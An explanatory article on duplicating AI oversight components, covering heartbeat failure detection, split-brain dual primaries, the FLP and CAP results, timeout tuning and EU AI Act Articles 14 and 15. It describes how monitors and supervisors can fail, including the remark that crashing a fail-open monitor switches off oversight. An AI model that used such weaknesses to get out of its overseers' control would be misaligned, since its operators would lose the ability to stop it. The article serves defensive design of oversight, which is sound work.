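# Failure detection and duplicate active controllers in redundant AI oversight

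## Why AI oversight is duplicated and why usually only one controller may act

In engineering, AI oversight is the set of components that monitor an AI system while it runs and limit what it can do. These components crash, hang and lose their network connections like any other software, so operators often run a second copy that can take over if the first fails. But if the second copy takes over while the first is still working, both send commands to the same system. Computer scientists and control engineers know this fault from databases, cloud services, refineries and power plants. No published account seems to describe it happening with two oversight components of an AI system, so its relevance to AI is inferred from those older fields.

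### Monitors, gateways, supervisors and safety controllers

A controller is any component whose commands change what another system does. A monitor inspects an AI system's behaviour or proposed actions and returns a verdict, so it is usually not a controller. For example, a company might use a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs with little human help) together with a monitor that reads every command the agent wants to run and returns "allow" or "block". A third component, the gateway, executes the command once it has the required approvals. The gateway has the password to the company's servers and the agent does not, so a blocked command never reaches a server.

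A supervisor is a controller that can pause, resume, restrict or stop an AI system. If an agent answers customers' emails and issues refunds, its supervisor might pause it whenever the refunds in one hour exceed a set amount, and resume it after a staff member has looked at the cases.

Physical machines need faster and simpler oversight. A safety controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over a physical system from a learned controller when the system comes too close to a limit. A learned controller's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. For instance, a neural network may steer a warehouse robot, while a safety controller brakes the robot as soon as a person comes within two metres.

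### What the failure of a lone overseer costs

If one of these exists in only one copy and that copy fails, the result depends on a choice the designer made beforehand. A system that fails open allows actions when it cannot reach the overseer, while one that fails closed blocks them.

If the coding agent's gateway fails open, the agent keeps running unchecked commands, and perhaps nobody notices until the damage appears. Anyone who can crash the monitor can also switch off the oversight. If the gateway fails closed, the agent stands idle until someone repairs the monitor. This is usually less harmful, but halting can also cause damage. An agent that halts halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete, and a drone in the air has no safe "do nothing" command. The consequences of a halt are well known in industrial control. *Formal Verification of Consistency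 for Systems with Redundant Controllers* (Johansson, Pourvatan and colleagues, 2024) lists offshore oil extraction, refineries and hydropower plants as settings where downtime can cause large financial losses or threaten lives.

A supervisor also keeps a record of its orders, which a crash can erase. If it pauses an agent and then crashes, the pause may stay in force with nothing left to lift it, or it may end when the supervisor restarts without that record.

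With a second copy, the designer can let the gateway fail closed and still keep the agent working through a single crash or a software update. This protects against faults that affect only one copy, such as a broken disk or a power cut. Two identical copies with the same programming error will probably fail together.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's consolidated AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to override the system's output and interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider may build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

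Under one paragraph of the article, a deployer using remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate.

Under the next article, *Article 15* in the European Commission's text, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. This wording permits redundancy but does not require it, and it applies to the AI system rather than the system's overseer. Still, a stop button works only while the component behind it is running. If a provider routes the stop through one supervisor on one machine,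 a single crash can disable it, and it is hard to see how anyone could effectively oversee the system during the outage. This argument for a backup rests on the purpose of the two articles, neither of which requires a backup for the stop function or specifies which of two copies should be in charge.

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives more detail in a non-binding guide to the robustness duty. It advises providers to keep copies of models, data and logs both locally and elsewhere, ideally on a second device or with a secure cloud host, and to prepare mechanisms for safe failure and recovery. In one example, a system that flags false reports to the police runs in data centres at several locations, so that the loss of one does not suspend the service. AESIA also advises that the system alert the responsible people when its robustness is compromised, and that it fail closed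 by shutting down automatically if they do not respond within a time the provider has established as safe. The guide's chapter on redundancy covers copying and recovery, but not which of two running copies should take precedence.

Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit checks, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Delays in the technical standards were one reason for the postponement, but according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), both dates are fixed and further delays would not move them. High-risk systems already on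 the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the list of products to which these articles apply directly, which matters for safety controllers on robots. The Commission must instead adopt acts that add the relevant requirements to the machinery law, and those acts are to apply by 2 August 2028. These rules do not cover a general coding or office agent unless someone uses it for one of the high-risk purposes, so for most such agents the case for duplication depends only on the consequences of failure.

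### Copies that vote and copies that wait

In active redundancy, one of the two basic ways to duplicate a component, all copies work at the same time on the same input, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on one result. If one copy fails, no other has to take over, because the rest have already computed the answer. The Space Shuttle's flight control system ran four computers in step and outvoted any that disagreed, with a fifth, independent computer as a backup. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) cites this system as a precedent for running several AI models side by side. Requiring two people to confirm a biometric match is a human version of the same arrangement, except that both must agree, rather than a majority.

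In standby redundancy, a primary controller runs the process while a backup waits. Johansson and colleagues describe this as the common approach in industrial control. The primary reads values from the process, computes its outputs and sends them to the valves, pumps and motors. It also copies its latest state to the backup at regular intervals, so that the backup can resume from the last state it received.

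Active redundancy works well for verdicts because a gateway can easily count "allow" and "block" votes and wait until enough have arrived. It is harder to use for controllers. Two copies that disagree produce a tie, so a majority vote needs at least three copies and a voter, which can itself fail. The copies must also receive the same inputs in the same order, or healthy ones will disagree. If each copy runs a large AI model, three copies cost about three times as much as one.

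A controller's commands depend on its own record of what has happened. Two controllers that cannot exchange messages build up different records, so each may issue a command that makes sense given its own record but is wrong according to the other's. If one commands a valve to open to 40 per cent and the other to 60 per cent, the valve cannot follow both, and swinging between the two settings may be worse than either. Johansson and colleagues warn that when a redundant pair loses its link, the controllers' internal states diverge and the equipment may receive inconsistent outputs. To prevent this, only one controller may act at a time, a rule they call "NoDualPrimary" and made the main safety property of the system they were checking.

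The rule that only one controller may act has exceptions. A second order to stop a machine that is already stopped does little harm, but problems arise with commands that can contradict each other, such as "pause" and "resume".

### Heartbeats, failover and the dual primary

Standby redundancy works only if the backup takes over when it should and stays passive otherwise. The backup usually decides by monitoring heartbeats, which are messages that the primary sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The timeout is the longest the backup will wait without receiving one, and designers often express it as a number of missed heartbeats. In the system that Johansson and colleagues modelled, the primary sends its heartbeats over two separate networks. The backup tolerates two misses in a row and treats a third on both networks as a sign of failure. The designers thought that tolerating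 two misses was enough because gigabit Ethernet seldom corrupts data and a heartbeat fits into a single standard frame.

A failure detector uses missed heartbeats to decide whether a component has failed. Once it declares the primary failed, failover passes the primary's role to the backup. A false suspicion is a declaration that a component has failed when it still works.

One cause of false suspicion is a network partition, a communication failure that splits working machines into groups that cannot reach each other. With only two controllers, each group is a single machine. The backup receives no heartbeats, its timeout expires, and it takes over while the primary is still running. Both controllers then act as primary, a condition known as dual primary or split-brain. Some makers of industrial controllers call it "non-synchronized active units".

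Makers of such equipment often connect a redundant pair with two links, and manuals advise laying them apart so that one accident does not cut both. Johansson and colleagues distinguish two policies for when one link fails. Some systems disable redundancy at once, which prevents the backup from taking over by mistake but also from taking over if the primary itself fails before the link is repaired. Other systems continue on the remaining link and risk a dual primary if that one fails too. The choice follows from the CAP theorem from distributed computing, according to which a system must give up either consistency (its parts agree) or availability (it keeps providing its service) during a partition. Systems that disable redundancy after one link fails can still end up with a dual primary if both links fail at the same moment, before the pair has had time to react.

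### Two supervisors and one agent

The same arrangement applies to AI oversight. Two supervisors, A and B, watch one AI agent, with A as the primary and B as the backup. A sends B a heartbeat every second, and B takes over after three consecutive misses, about three seconds after the last heartbeat arrived. They run on separate machines, and both hold the credentials to pause, resume, restrict or stop the agent, because B could not take over without them. A has paused the agent because a person must review what it proposes to do before it may continue. A has recorded the pause and the reason for it, but B doesn't have this information until A copies it over.

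Three missed heartbeats in a row raise two questions, whether A has failed and who now has authority over the agent. Johansson and colleagues likewise separate how the backup should learn of a failure from when it should become primary. Usually one answer seems to settle both questions, because A has crashed and B is therefore in charge.

Whether a supervisor has failed and whether it holds authority are separate questions. An operator who wants to update A's software may hand authority to B while A is healthy, leaving A running without authority. Or A may crash, leaving no working supervisor in charge for the three seconds that B waits. B can only estimate A's condition from the messages that do or do not arrive. Authority depends on a rule, which works only if A, B and the component that carries out their commands all apply it in the same way. If that component accepts commands only from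 B, a mistaken belief about A's health cannot put two supervisors in command of the agent.

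## Why silence cannot prove that a controller is dead

### Four causes of the same silence

Suppose supervisor B received a heartbeat from supervisor A at noon and has received nothing since. A may have crashed. The operating system may have paused A's program, for instance to move it to another machine. A may be so overloaded that its next heartbeat is late. Or a switch between the two may have failed, so A's heartbeats never arrive. Only the crash leaves A unable to command the agent. If the switch failed, A is still working normally, and if A is paused or slow, it will continue as primary as soon as it gets processor time.

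B cannot tell these cases apart, and the consequence follows in four steps:

1. B's program can use only its stored data, its clock and the messages it receives. While the silence lasts, these are the same in all four cases.
2. The same program with the same inputs does the same thing, so whatever B does three seconds after noon in one case, it does in all of them.
3. A backup is useful only if it takes over after a crash, so there must be some length of silence after which B takes over from a crashed A.
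4. If a working A is silent for that long, B takes over from it as well.

Refining the rule does not avoid this problem. A longer timeout makes the mistake rarer, but the same argument applies to the longer silence. If B decides at random whether to take over, the odds that it does are the same in all four cases. B can send A a query, but it gets no reply during the silence in any of the cases. A third machine might still reach A when B cannot, but if it also gets no reply, the possible causes are the same.

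Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), point out that if machine B suspects that machine A has crashed, sends it a message and gets a reply, the reply proves that A had not crashed when the suspicion began. No message from A can prove that it has crashed, because a crashed machine sends none. A heartbeat proves only that A was running when it sent the heartbeat.

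### Known, unknown and missing time limits

Step 4 matters only if a working A can be silent for long enough to trigger the takeover. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes systems by two limits that determine whether this can happen. Δ is the longest time a message can take to arrive, and Φ is the largest factor by which one working processor can run slower than another.

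In a synchronous system, both limits exist and the designers know them, so silence can prove that a controller has stopped. If A sends a heartbeat every second and the network delivers every message within 0.2 seconds, B must receive each heartbeat within 1.2 seconds of the last. A longer silence means that A has stopped. The 1.2-second limit depends on Φ as well as Δ, because A must run fast enough to send each heartbeat on time.

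An asynchronous system has no limit on how long a message can take to arrive or how long a working machine can take over its next step. Either may take a millisecond or a week.

Partial synchrony lies between these and comes in two forms. In the first, the limits exist but nobody knows them in advance. In the second, the designers know the limits, but they hold only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilisation time. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all. The second form is closer to an ordinary network, which usually delivers messages promptly but sometimes delays or loses them. No real network keeps within the limits forever, but Dwork and colleagues note that the limits need to hold only until the protocol has finished.

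Dwork and colleagues reject picking a value for Δ and treating any machine that exceeds it as faulty. If the value is too small, every processor could soon count as faulty, and the definition of agreement does not require faulty processors to agree with anyone. In the example, B can classify A as failed, but this does not stop A from sending commands.

They suggest separating two requirements. Safety means that no two working processors ever decide differently, and it must hold however late messages arrive. Termination means that every working processor eventually decides, and a protocol needs to achieve this only once delays have settled. They also show that a protocol that works under the second form of partial synchrony is safe in an asynchronous system. If processors disagreed in an asynchronous system, they would do so at some definite time, and the network could still settle afterwards,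 so the protocol would have failed under partial synchrony too.

This safety requires more machines. When communication is only partially synchronous, a protocol needs at least 2*t* + 1 processors to survive *t* crashes, so it needs three to survive one crash. Some protocols for synchronous systems can tolerate any number of crashes.

### What Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved

Without time limits, no protocol can guarantee that the machines will ever agree. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied the consensus problem in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). In this problem, each process (a running program) starts with a 0 or a 1, and all those that decide must choose the same value. Both outcomes must be possible, so the protocol cannot always produce 0. For the two supervisors, 0 could mean "A is primary" and 1 "B is primary".

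"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" proves that no deterministic protocol in a fully asynchronous system can guarantee a decision if even one process may crash without warning. The result holds even if the network delivers every message exactly once and at least one process, rather than all of them, must eventually decide.

In the proof, a state is bivalent if both outcomes are still possible from it. At least one starting state must be bivalent. Otherwise the starting values alone would fix the outcome, and if we changed one process's value at a time to get from a combination that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1, one of those changes would switch the outcome. But if the process whose value changed crashes before it does anything, the others receive nothing from it and must reach the same decision in both cases, which is a contradiction.

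"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" then shows that the network can always deliver the next message due, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves the state bivalent, with both outcomes still possible. If it could not, there would be a moment at which a single step by one process settled the outcome. If that process fell silent just then, the others would have to decide without it, and its next step could still contradict them. By repeating such deliveries, the network can postpone the decision forever, even though no process crashes and every message arrives. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the protocol cannot rely on hearing from any particular process.

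The theorem proves less than its reputation suggests. The proof assumes, rather than shows, that nobody can tell a dead process from a slow one. It also rules out synchronised clocks and timeouts, so the result does not apply directly to B, which uses a timeout. The protocols it covers may never decide, but they need not make inconsistent decisions, and the proof does not give the probability of an endless run. Fischer and colleagues write that their results do not show that such problems are unsolvable in practice. They recommend more realistic timing assumptions or a weaker requirement, such as a decision with probability 1. They also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if more than half of the processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run.

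### Failure detectors that may be wrong

Chandra and Toueg kept the asynchronous system and added a failure detector that can make mistakes. Each process has its own detector module, which lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The module can add a process and later remove it, and modules on different machines may hold different lists.

Completeness limits the crashes that a detector misses. Under strong completeness, every working process eventually and permanently suspects each crashed process, while weak completeness requires this of only one working process. A detector that always suspects everyone is complete but useless, so the definition also requires accuracy, which limits false suspicions. The table gives the four kinds of accuracy and what each would allow B to do if both supervisors keep working.

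| Accuracy | Definition | What B may do to a working A |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No process suspects another before it crashes | Never suspect it |
| Weak | There is a working process that nobody ever suspects | Suspect it permanently, if A never suspects B |
| Eventual strong | From some moment on, no working process suspects another | Suspect it any finite number of times, then stop |
| Eventual weak | From some moment on, there is a working process that no working process suspects | Suspect it permanently, if A eventually stops suspecting B |

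Two kinds of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes of failure detector. Processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by sending each other their lists of suspects, so the eight classes reduce to four. A detector with strong completeness and strong accuracy is called perfect, and one with strong completeness and eventual strong accuracy is called eventually perfect. The two weak kinds of accuracy are of little use to a pair of supervisors, since B could wrongly suspect A forever without violating them.

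Under partial synchrony, ordinary heartbeats are enough to build an eventually perfect detector. If B's timeout expires, B suspects A. If a heartbeat then arrives, B stops suspecting A and lengthens the timeout. If the timeout starts at three seconds and grows by one second after each mistake, and a working A is never silent for more than 6.5 seconds, B can wrongly suspect A at timeouts of three, four, five and six seconds, but not at seven. The number of mistakes is finite, but it depends on the longest silence, which nobody knows in advance. Before the network settles, silences can be of any length, so the definition sets no maximum number of mistakes.

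Consensus can tolerate false suspicions. In Chandra and Toueg's protocol, the processes take turns as coordinator. The coordinator collects values from a majority, sends one of them to everybody, and announces a decision once a majority has accepted it. A process that suspects the coordinator refuses the value and moves on to the next round. A false suspicion may therefore waste a round, but it cannot produce two different decisions, because any two majorities share a member and each new coordinator must adopt the most recently accepted value it receives. Once the suspicions stop for long enough, some coordinator succeeds. If they never stop, the processes may never decide.

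The protocol therefore needs very little from its detector. *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, by Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, identifies the weakest detector that suffices and describes it as giving "surprisingly little information" about which processes have crashed.

A supervisor that acts on every suspicion lacks this protection. When B suspects A, B takes over and starts sending commands. A late heartbeat will remove A from B's list of suspects, but it cannot undo a "resume" that the agent has already obeyed. A single false suspicion can therefore create a dual primary, even if false suspicions eventually stop.

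The two supervisors cannot solve this by running the consensus protocol between themselves, because it needs more than half of the processes to be working and after one crash only half of the pair remains. Chandra and Toueg prove that no other protocol can do better, even with an eventually perfect detector. For a pair, the proof compares three runs of a protocol that supposedly survives one crash:

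- B is dead from the start. A proposes itself and, since it cannot wait for B, eventually decides "A is primary".
- A is dead from the start. B proposes itself and eventually decides "B is primary".
- Both are working and each proposes itself, but the network delays every message between them until both have decided. A receives exactly what it received in the first run and B what it received in the second, so each declares itself primary.

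In the third run, each module wrongly suspects the other supervisor once and then corrects itself, which an eventually perfect detector is allowed to do. The network also delivers every message, but too late.

Another approach is to remove every suspected process, even if it is still working. Isis, a toolkit for building distributed systems, removed suspects from its groups so that the remaining programs never had to deal with a suspect that was still active. Each false suspicion therefore removed a working process, and too many could shut the system down. To avoid this, Isis needed cautious timeouts, longer than ten seconds in the version that Chandra and Toueg describe. *A Realistic Look at Failure Detectors* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui, 2002) shows why designers accept this drawback. If there is no limit on how many processes may crash, a perfect detector is the weakest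 realistic kind that solves the basic agreement problems. The paper suggests that this helps to explain why most reliable systems include a service that imitates one. To imitate a perfect detector here, B would need a way to remove A from control even when B cannot reach A.

### No primary or two

During a network partition, a system must choose between consistency and availability. Gilbert and Lynch proved this result, known as the CAP theorem, in their 2002 paper *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. The computer scientist Eric Brewer had proposed it two years earlier. In the paper, consistency means that every operation appears to happen at a single instant, as if one machine handled all requests one at a time. Availability means that every request reaching a working machine eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means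 that both of these hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The proof assumes that the machines are split into two groups and that every message between them is lost. A client writes a new value to the first group, which must confirm the write because it has to be available. Another client then reads the value from the second group. That group must also respond, but it has not received the new value, so it returns the old one and breaks consistency.

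The supervisors store the name of the primary. Before the partition, both copies contain "A". During the partition, B writes "B" in its own copy and takes over, while A reads "A" in its copy and continues as primary. To prevent this, at least one of them must refuse to act until contact returns. Similarly, *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* explains that a database algorithm that makes multiple copies appear to be one may have to delay operations until the partition ends.

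If A stops hearing from B, it can keep acting or stop, and if B stops hearing from A, it can take over or stay passive. A pair with no outside help therefore has four possible designs. The table shows how many primaries each design produces.

| A's response to silence | B's response to silence | A has crashed | B has crashed | Both work, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps acting | Takes over | One | One | Two |
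| Keeps acting | Stays passive | None | One | One |
| Stops | Takes over | One | None | One, if A stops first |
| Stops | Stays passive | None | None | None |

When primary A and backup B lose contact, no design guarantees exactly one primary in every case. If B takes over whenever it stops hearing from A, as in ordinary automatic failover, a cut link leaves both active. If B waits for someone to intervene, the system avoids a dual primary, but a crash of A leaves the agent without a supervisor until someone does. If B takes over automatically and A stops itself when it loses contact with B, A must stop before B starts although they cannot exchange messages, and a crash of B also halts a healthy A. Two overseers must therefore risk having either no primary or two during a partition. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, a later review by Gilbert and Lynch, treats the theorem as one case of a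 general trade-off between safety and liveness (making progress) in unreliable systems.

In *Consistency Before Availability*, Johansson, Rågberger and colleagues argue that if a pair of industrial controllers cannot guarantee a single primary, no output is better than conflicting outputs, because the modules that drive the equipment can switch to preset values when updates stop. The same preference suits AI supervisors only if the agent also has a safe state to fall back on when no supervisor is in charge.

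### Dedicated links and real-time networks

Two controllers in one cabinet, however, joined by their own cable and running real-time operating systems, can have known limits on both message delay and processing time. If those limits hold and no message is lost, a silence longer than they allow proves that A has stopped. Gilbert and Lynch also accept that a system can be both consistent and available where partitions do not occur, and give local networks and company intranets as examples.

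The condition about missing messages is the hardest to guarantee. In a second theorem, Gilbert and Lynch give every machine a clock that runs at the same rate and set a known limit on how long a message can take, but still let the network lose messages. The impossibility remains, because a dropped message never arrives, however long a machine waits for it. Clocks do allow the system to be consistent whenever all messages arrive and to return outdated answers only when some are lost. Likewise, with the limits in the earlier example, B can detect after 1.2 seconds that something has failed, but not whether it was A or the cable. The network port on B's machine may not distinguish the two, since it can lose its signal both when someone cuts the cable and when A's machine loses power.

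A guarantee about the link also does not cover the computers at its ends. If A runs on a rented virtual machine, the host can pause it for longer than B's timeout even while the link is working. Dwork and colleagues cite a proof that no consensus protocol can survive even one crash unless both message delay and processor speed have limits. Chandra and Toueg add that unexpected workloads cause delays in practice, so assumptions about timing are "at best, probabilistic".

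A second cable makes a partition less likely, but Johansson and colleagues note that the probability of one stays above zero even with duplicated networks. Their detector has an optional shortcut for controller pairs connected by two networks. If heartbeats stop on both networks at almost the same moment, the backup assumes that the primary has failed, because two separate network faults so close together are improbable. This makes takeover faster but adds a small risk of error. The shortcut depends on the two networks failing independently, so a fault in a shared power supply or a faulty configuration copied to both could make the backup take over while the primary is still running.

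Industrial controllers are also moving away from the conditions in which the objection holds. Johansson and colleagues describe a shift from special hardware to software that depends entirely on ordinary networks and may run in the cloud. Supervisors for AI agents will probably run in the cloud from the start, alongside the agents they watch. Designers can measure how long a working supervisor usually stays silent but cannot be sure of the maximum.

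## Choosing a timeout: fast detection against false alarms

No timeout rules out false suspicion, so the designer of a redundant pair must decide how often B may replace a working A in return for a faster takeover when A crashes. Engineers can estimate the false takeover rate and the takeover time, but the estimates depend heavily on how they assume heartbeats get lost.

### Measuring speed and accuracy

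Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, describe a failure detector by three measures:

- Detection time runs from a crash to the moment the detector begins to suspect the crashed machine for good.
- Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next, while the monitored machine keeps working.
- Mistake duration is the time the detector takes to withdraw a false suspicion.

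Accuracy needs two measures, the share of time a detector is right and how often it makes mistakes, because a detector can be right most of the time and still make mistakes often. Suppose one detector repeatedly trusts a working machine for 12 seconds and then suspects it for 4, while another trusts it for 3 seconds and suspects it for 1. Both are right 75 per cent of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. A third detector that alternates 8 seconds of trust with 8 of suspicion makes one mistake every 16 seconds, like the first, but is right only half the time.

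Other measures of accuracy follow from these two. The rate of mistakes is one divided by the average recurrence time. The share of time the detector is right is one minus the ratio of the average mistake duration to the average recurrence time.

The most important measure depends on what a suspicion triggers. A dashboard that shows whether A is running should be right as much of the time as possible. If B takes over as soon as it suspects A has failed, every mistake causes a takeover, so the mistake recurrence time matters most.

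### From heartbeats to detection time

In the running example, A sends a heartbeat every second and B takes over after three misses. If A crashes just after sending a heartbeat, B waits the full three seconds after that heartbeat arrives. If A crashes just before the next heartbeat is due, almost one second of that wait has already passed. Detection therefore takes between two and three seconds, plus the time the last heartbeat spent on the network. In general, with a heartbeat interval η and a timeout of *k* intervals, detection takes between (*k* − 1)η and *k*η, plus that delay. Designers also add a small margin to the timeout, because with exactly three seconds B would count the third heartbeat as missing if it came a few milliseconds late.

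Chen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in a timer that restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat travels unusually fast, the timer for the next one starts early and is more likely to expire too soon. If the last heartbeat before a crash travels slowly, its extra delay adds to the detection time. In many systems the longest delay is orders of magnitude above the average, so worst-case detection is slow.

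In the detector that Chen and colleagues propose, B sets a deadline for each heartbeat by adding a fixed allowance δ to the time at which A sends it. At each deadline, B keeps trusting A only if it has received that heartbeat or a later one. In the worst case, A crashes just after sending a heartbeat. The next would have been due η later, and B notices its absence δ after that, so detection never takes longer than η + δ, however slowly the last heartbeat travelled. Chen and colleagues prove that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time is right for a larger share of the time. The basic version needs synchronised clocks, but they also describe one that does not.

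A designer can also calculate the settings from the requirements. In one example from the paper, the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds and, on average, make at most one mistake a month and correct it within a minute. The network loses 1 per cent of messages and delivers the rest after 0.02 seconds on average. The procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and an allowance of 20.03 seconds. With these settings, B suspects a working A only if three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive by the deadline, the last of them sent less than a tenth of a second before it.

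### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose the network between the two supervisors loses 0.1 per cent of heartbeats, each independently. The probability of losing three in a row is 0.001³, or 10⁻⁹. At one heartbeat a second, this happens about once in a billion seconds, or 32 years. A company that runs 1,000 such pairs should expect one false suspicion about every 12 days.

The table shows how the average time between false suspicions changes with the number of misses and the loss rate.

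| Misses before takeover | Longest detection time, without network delay | One pair, 0.1% loss | 1,000 pairs, 0.1% loss | One pair, 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 17 minutes | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 12 days | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| 3 | 3 seconds | 32 years | 12 days | 12 days |
| 4 | 4 seconds | 32,000 years | 32 years | 3 years |

At 0.1 per cent message loss, each extra second of waiting makes false suspicions a thousand times rarer, but other factors complicate the choice of timeout.

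If the host machine also stalls A's program for five seconds once a month, B receives no heartbeats for between five and six seconds and takes over every time. In 32 years, one pair has about 380 false suspicions from stalls and one from lost heartbeats. Across 1,000 pairs, stalls cause about 33 false suspicions a day.

Waiting for a fourth miss would almost eliminate the alarms from independent losses but reduce the total by less than 0.3 per cent. Sending ten heartbeats a second and waiting for thirty misses would not help either, because a paused program sends no heartbeats. Only a longer timeout would help, and one of seven seconds would cover the stall and the loss of the first heartbeat after it, but would leave the agent without a supervisor for up to seven seconds after a real crash.

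The calculation multiplies three probabilities, which is valid only if the losses are independent. A stall violates that assumption because it removes several heartbeats at once. Chen and colleagues also assume independence, and note that in practice it holds only if heartbeats are far enough apart, with the spacing needed depending on the system.

### Losses come in bursts

Networks also lose heartbeats in bursts. For *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from a computer in Switzerland to one in Japan for a week. Neither computer failed, and both had processor time to spare. Of the 5,845,712 heartbeats sent, 23,191 (about 0.4 per cent) never arrived. These losses came in only 814 bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes and removed 1,093 heartbeats in a row.

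Forty-eight of the bursts lasted at least 34 heartbeats, or more than three seconds. If the Swiss computer had sent one heartbeat a second, each of these bursts would probably have removed at least three in a row, and a backup with a three-miss rule would have made 48 mistakes in the week. Independent losses at the same rate would cause about one such mistake in six months.

This was an intercontinental connection in 2004, and two supervisors in one data centre should do much better. But a designer could not have predicted the 48 mistakes on that link from its average loss rate. To predict false suspicions, a designer should record the length of each silence from a working supervisor over weeks rather than hours, and count how many exceed each candidate timeout.

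### Timeouts that adjust themselves

A network may behave differently in working hours and at night. An adaptive detector estimates the next arrival from recent heartbeats and changes its timeout accordingly. Chen and colleagues describe one that recalculates η and δ from the latest loss rate, average delay and delay variance.

The phi accrual detector that Hayashibara and colleagues tested replaces the choice between "trust" and "suspect" with a number, φ, that rises during a silence:

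φ = −log₁₀ *P*(*t*)

Here *t* is the time since the last heartbeat, and *P*(*t*) is the estimated probability that a working machine's next heartbeat takes longer than *t*. The detector stores the most recent arrival times, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between them, and assumes the gaps follow a normal distribution. If B takes over when φ reaches 1, the estimated chance that a late heartbeat will show the takeover was a mistake is 10 per cent. That chance falls to 1 per cent if B waits until φ reaches 2, and to 0.1 per cent at 3.

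If A's heartbeats arrive one second apart on average with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, φ reaches 1 after 1.13 seconds of silence, 3 after 1.31 seconds and 8 after 1.56 seconds. If the network becomes less regular and the standard deviation rises to 0.5 seconds, φ takes 3.8 seconds to reach 8, so the same threshold gives a longer timeout. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes the same formula in Pekko, a current software toolkit for distributed programs that sends heartbeats every second by default.

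A number also allows graded responses. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master computer that hands out jobs to workers. At a low φ it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, at a moderate φ it gives that worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high φ it removes the worker from its list. Supervisor B could likewise load A's latest records and alert a member of staff at a low φ, when a mistake would do little harm, and take over only at a high φ.

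Designers can also separate suspicion from takeover without φ. The Microsoft Cluster Service, an early product for moving programs off failed Windows servers, suspected a server after only two missed heartbeats. The remaining servers then worked out which servers still belonged to the cluster before taking over anything (Vogels, Dumitriu and colleagues, 1998, *The Design and Architecture of the Microsoft Cluster Service*).

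The weak point of phi accrual is its assumption that the gaps between heartbeats follow a normal distribution, which makes long silences look almost impossible. With a mean gap of one second and a standard deviation of 0.1, a five-second silence gives a φ of about 350. The formula therefore puts the odds that A is still alive at one in 10³⁵⁰, although in the example a working A falls silent for that long every month. Past data would not correct this, because a window of 1,000 one-second heartbeats covers less than 17 minutes and no longer contains last month's stall. In the week-long recording, the mean and standard deviation of the gaps were both about 104 milliseconds, even though most heartbeats arrived on schedule. A normal distribution does not fit these gaps, because it would require some of them to be negative.

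Hayashibara and colleagues replayed the recording to compare detectors, and phi accrual performed about as well as Chen's. It did slightly better when tuned for speed and slightly worse when tuned for caution. They claim that its advantage is flexibility rather than accuracy. For a pair of supervisors, a threshold of 8 should not be read as one mistake in 100 million.

### Asking other machines

B can also ask a third machine whether it can reach A. SWIM, a protocol that large groups of computers use to track which members are running, works this way. Das, Gupta and Motivala designed it because traffic from traditional heartbeats can grow with the square of the group's size (*SWIM*). If 1,000 machines each send a heartbeat to every other machine once a second, the network carries 999,000 heartbeats a second.

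In each round, a SWIM member picks one other member and sends it a short message called a ping. If no reply comes in time, it asks several other members to ping the same machine and pass on any reply. If each message independently has a 95 per cent chance of arriving, a direct ping and its reply fail 9.75 per cent of the time. An indirect ping needs four messages and fails 18.5 per cent of the time. But the chance that the direct ping and three indirect ones all fail is only 0.06 per cent. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois also describe false alarms falling exponentially as the load from extra pings rises.

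If a member doesn't answer in a round of pings, the group suspects it but doesn't remove it immediately. The suspicion spreads from machine to machine, and the suspect has a fixed time to send a message refuting it. Indirect pings, which other machines send to the suspect, deal well with a broken link between two particular machines. They help less if the suspect is slow, because the other machines don't get a timely reply either.

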